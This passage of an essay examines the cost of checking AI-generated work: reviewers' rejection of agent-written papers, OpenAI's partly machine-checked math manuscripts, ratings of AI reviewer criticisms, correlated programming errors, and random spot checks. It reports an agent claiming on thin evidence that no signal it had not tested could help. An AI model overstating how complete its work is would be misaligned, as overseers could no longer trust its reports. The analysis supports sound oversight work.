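Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when changes in incoming data have made a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for each question. It did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

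Grading required experts on the exact question and took "days on the review", so the experiment covered only two papers. The authors had also spent months on these questions. But their published criticisms mostly came from reading the papers, not from repeating the agents' experiments.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on detecting changed data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could help. The agent was claiming to have missed nothing, and Nguyen could reject that claim for thin evidence without finding a signal that worked. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described different detectors, and recognised the proposed method as earlier researchers' work. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, pointed out that the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by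 counting words typical of it, which could exaggerate the effect.

A reader could confirm several of these flaws in minutes, but certifying a result would have taken much longer. Nguyen agreed with the narrower finding that the agent's chosen signals don't work, and said he knew this from his own experience in the field. He could endorse it because he had, in effect, already done the work. A reviewer without that experience might have had to repeat the experiments. So $k$ was close to one if you count the months of research that enabled the reviewers to judge, and small if you don't.

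The agents also had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. They also warn that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good, because both papers deserved rejection. The human reviewers may have had biases of their own, since they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

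### Hundreds of proofs, fewer than half machine-checked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the unsuccessful attempts took as much computing, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each published group.

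Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Mathematicians don't have to recheck the logic of these proofs, but they still have to check that each formal theorem states the intended result. This is probably easier than the equivalent check for most software, because other mathematicians had already stated many of the problems precisely.

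For the other results, experts have to read the proofs. Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae cites a report that credits outside experts.

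Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

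In August, OpenAI had published a much smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company wrote that it had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. A Lean proof can't show whether ideas are properly credited, so experts still had to read the nearly 250-page paper. Scientific American reported that they found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent research without proper citation.

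OpenAI's best-known proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, gives a rough estimate of $k$. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The ratio is about 0.19, but the 17 hours include writing the formal proof as well as checking it.

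However, the formal proof may not be the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that one lemma in the paper claims a stronger inequality than the Lean version proves, so the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the research, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can trust the answer, but anyone who wants to use the paper's method still has to check it line by line.

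Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

### Expert ratings of AI criticism

Checking even a short criticism can require re-deriving a result if the criticism's importance depends on a computation the reader hasn't seen. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers. A scientist judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

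One AI criticism concerned a paper's program for simulating the motion of molecules. At each step, the program solves an equation involving a matrix, and the reviewer pointed out that this could fail if the matrix became singular, meaning it had no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by running one line of the program on a singular matrix. But to find out whether it affected the paper's results, you need to know which matrices came up in the researchers' runs. The paper apparently didn't report them, so you have to run the simulation again.

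The ratings took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. That is far too little time to redo the research, so the scientists must have confirmed most criticisms in a quicker way or accepted a risk of being wrong. The papers had an average of 297 code files each, although half had 18 or fewer. Some scientists used another AI to check claims about code, which saves effort but makes the rating depend partly on a model that may share the first one's misunderstandings.

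On the three ratings combined, the AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in the human reviews. These results support using AI critics, but the ratings are less conclusive than a failed test, because a plausible criticism of an experiment can be wrong for reasons that only repeating the experiment would reveal.

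### Why cases like these don't give a rate

We can't tell from these cases how often checking requires redoing the work. Kirgis and colleagues chose open-ended questions because earlier experiments had concentrated on tasks that could be checked automatically. OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and journalists wrote about the ones that caused arguments. Agent tasks that someone checked in a minute would not appear in a case report, even if there were thousands of them.

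OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts in the mathematics release, or about 2.4%, almost immediately. Most of the others had not yet had a careful independent reading, so this figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the error rate.

To measure how often checking requires redoing the work, researchers would have to take a random sample of the tasks that people delegate to agents and record how long the same experts need to do each task and to check the result. They would also have to decide in advance how thorough the check must be, because judging that a simulation is probably good enough may take an hour, while certifying it may take longer than writing it did.

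### Whether doing it twice is a sound check

Redoing the work can fail to expose a mistake because both attempts can contain it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All 27 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

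Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs on average. Different programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

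Writing the program a second time was still a good check. Based on the counts of joint failures, if two of the programs were picked at random, the second would fail on about 2% of the inputs on which the first failed. Comparing their outputs would therefore have exposed at least 98% of the first program's failures on the inputs tested. The roughly 2% that the comparison could miss is about 35 times the 0.05% or so expected if the programs failed independently.

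These programmers were different people at two universities. If the same model does the work twice, its attempts are likely to share more mistakes, as the experiments on models judging their own solutions suggest. The two attempts also rely on the same specification. If nobody told either programmer that the hospital sends children to a separate doctor, both simulations will be wrong in the same way.

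Shared blind spots also make estimates of what a search missed too low. Suppose one agent finds 40 vulnerabilities in a program and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second agent found 60% of the first agent's vulnerabilities. If it also found 60% of the others, the program has 50. Together the agents have found 46, so four remain. But if both agents tend to find the easy ones, more than four remain. Kim and colleagues found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this overlap may be real problems that are easy to spot, but it also suggests that AI reviewers tend to look in the same places.

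For matters of judgement, a second attempt may disagree with the first. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Someone then has to work out which verdict is right, or whether the question has a clear answer.

### Getting by with less

A metamorphic test, the same kind of test as swapping the two meeting-room bookings, can catch errors in the hospital simulation without a second simulation to compare it with. Doubling every duration in the input (the gaps between arrivals, the length of treatment and how long patients will wait before giving up) should double the average wait. A program that ignored the input and fixed every treatment at 15 minutes would fail this test.

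But suppose the program has a different bug and records a wait of zero for every patient who gives up and leaves. With two doctors, 10 of 100 patients leave and the other 90 wait 30 minutes each, so the program reports an average of 27 minutes. Doubling all the times gives an average of 54, as it should, so this check misses the bug.

Removing a doctor might expose a bug that counts patients who leave without being seen as waiting zero minutes. Suppose that with one doctor, 60 patients leave and 40 wait 50 minutes each. The program then reports an average wait of 20 minutes, which makes the department look faster with fewer doctors. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove there is a bug. Even in a correct program that averages only over patients who were seen, an extra doctor can sometimes raise the average, because people who would have gone home now stay and wait. So the tester has to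 understand the problem well enough to know which rules hold.

Random spot checks save work in another way. If $d$ of $n$ items are wrong and you check $m$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one error is

$$1 - \binom{n-d}{m} \bigg/ \binom{n}{m}.$$

For the agent's 200 edits, this gives:

| Wrong edits | Chance of finding one with 30 checks | Chance of finding one with 100 checks |
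|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 4 | 48% | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% |

Checking 30 of the 200 items takes only 15% as much work as checking them all and will almost certainly reveal careless work. But if a single wrong edit could bring down the system, you would have to check 190 items to have a 95% chance of finding it. As with Freivalds' random test, the agent must not be able to predict which items you will check. Sampling from the agent's list also gives you no information about calls that aren't on it.

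Another option is to require the generator to save intermediate results that someone can check. The researchers who simulated molecules could have reported how close each matrix came to being singular. The hospital's agent could save a table of each simulated patient's arrival, wait and treatment times, and a reviewer could then notice ten patients who were listed as waiting zero minutes but never saw a doctor.

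Developers of AI research systems often don't provide this kind of record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers) needed to reproduce a run.

Reproducing a run shows that the reported numbers came from the code, but any bug will produce the same wrong numbers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested supplied a script that reproduced all their results, but the experts still rejected the papers because the experiments were poorly chosen. Intermediate results are also limited to what the generator included, so the hospital won't learn from a table of simulated patients that the agent left out everyone who arrives by ambulance.
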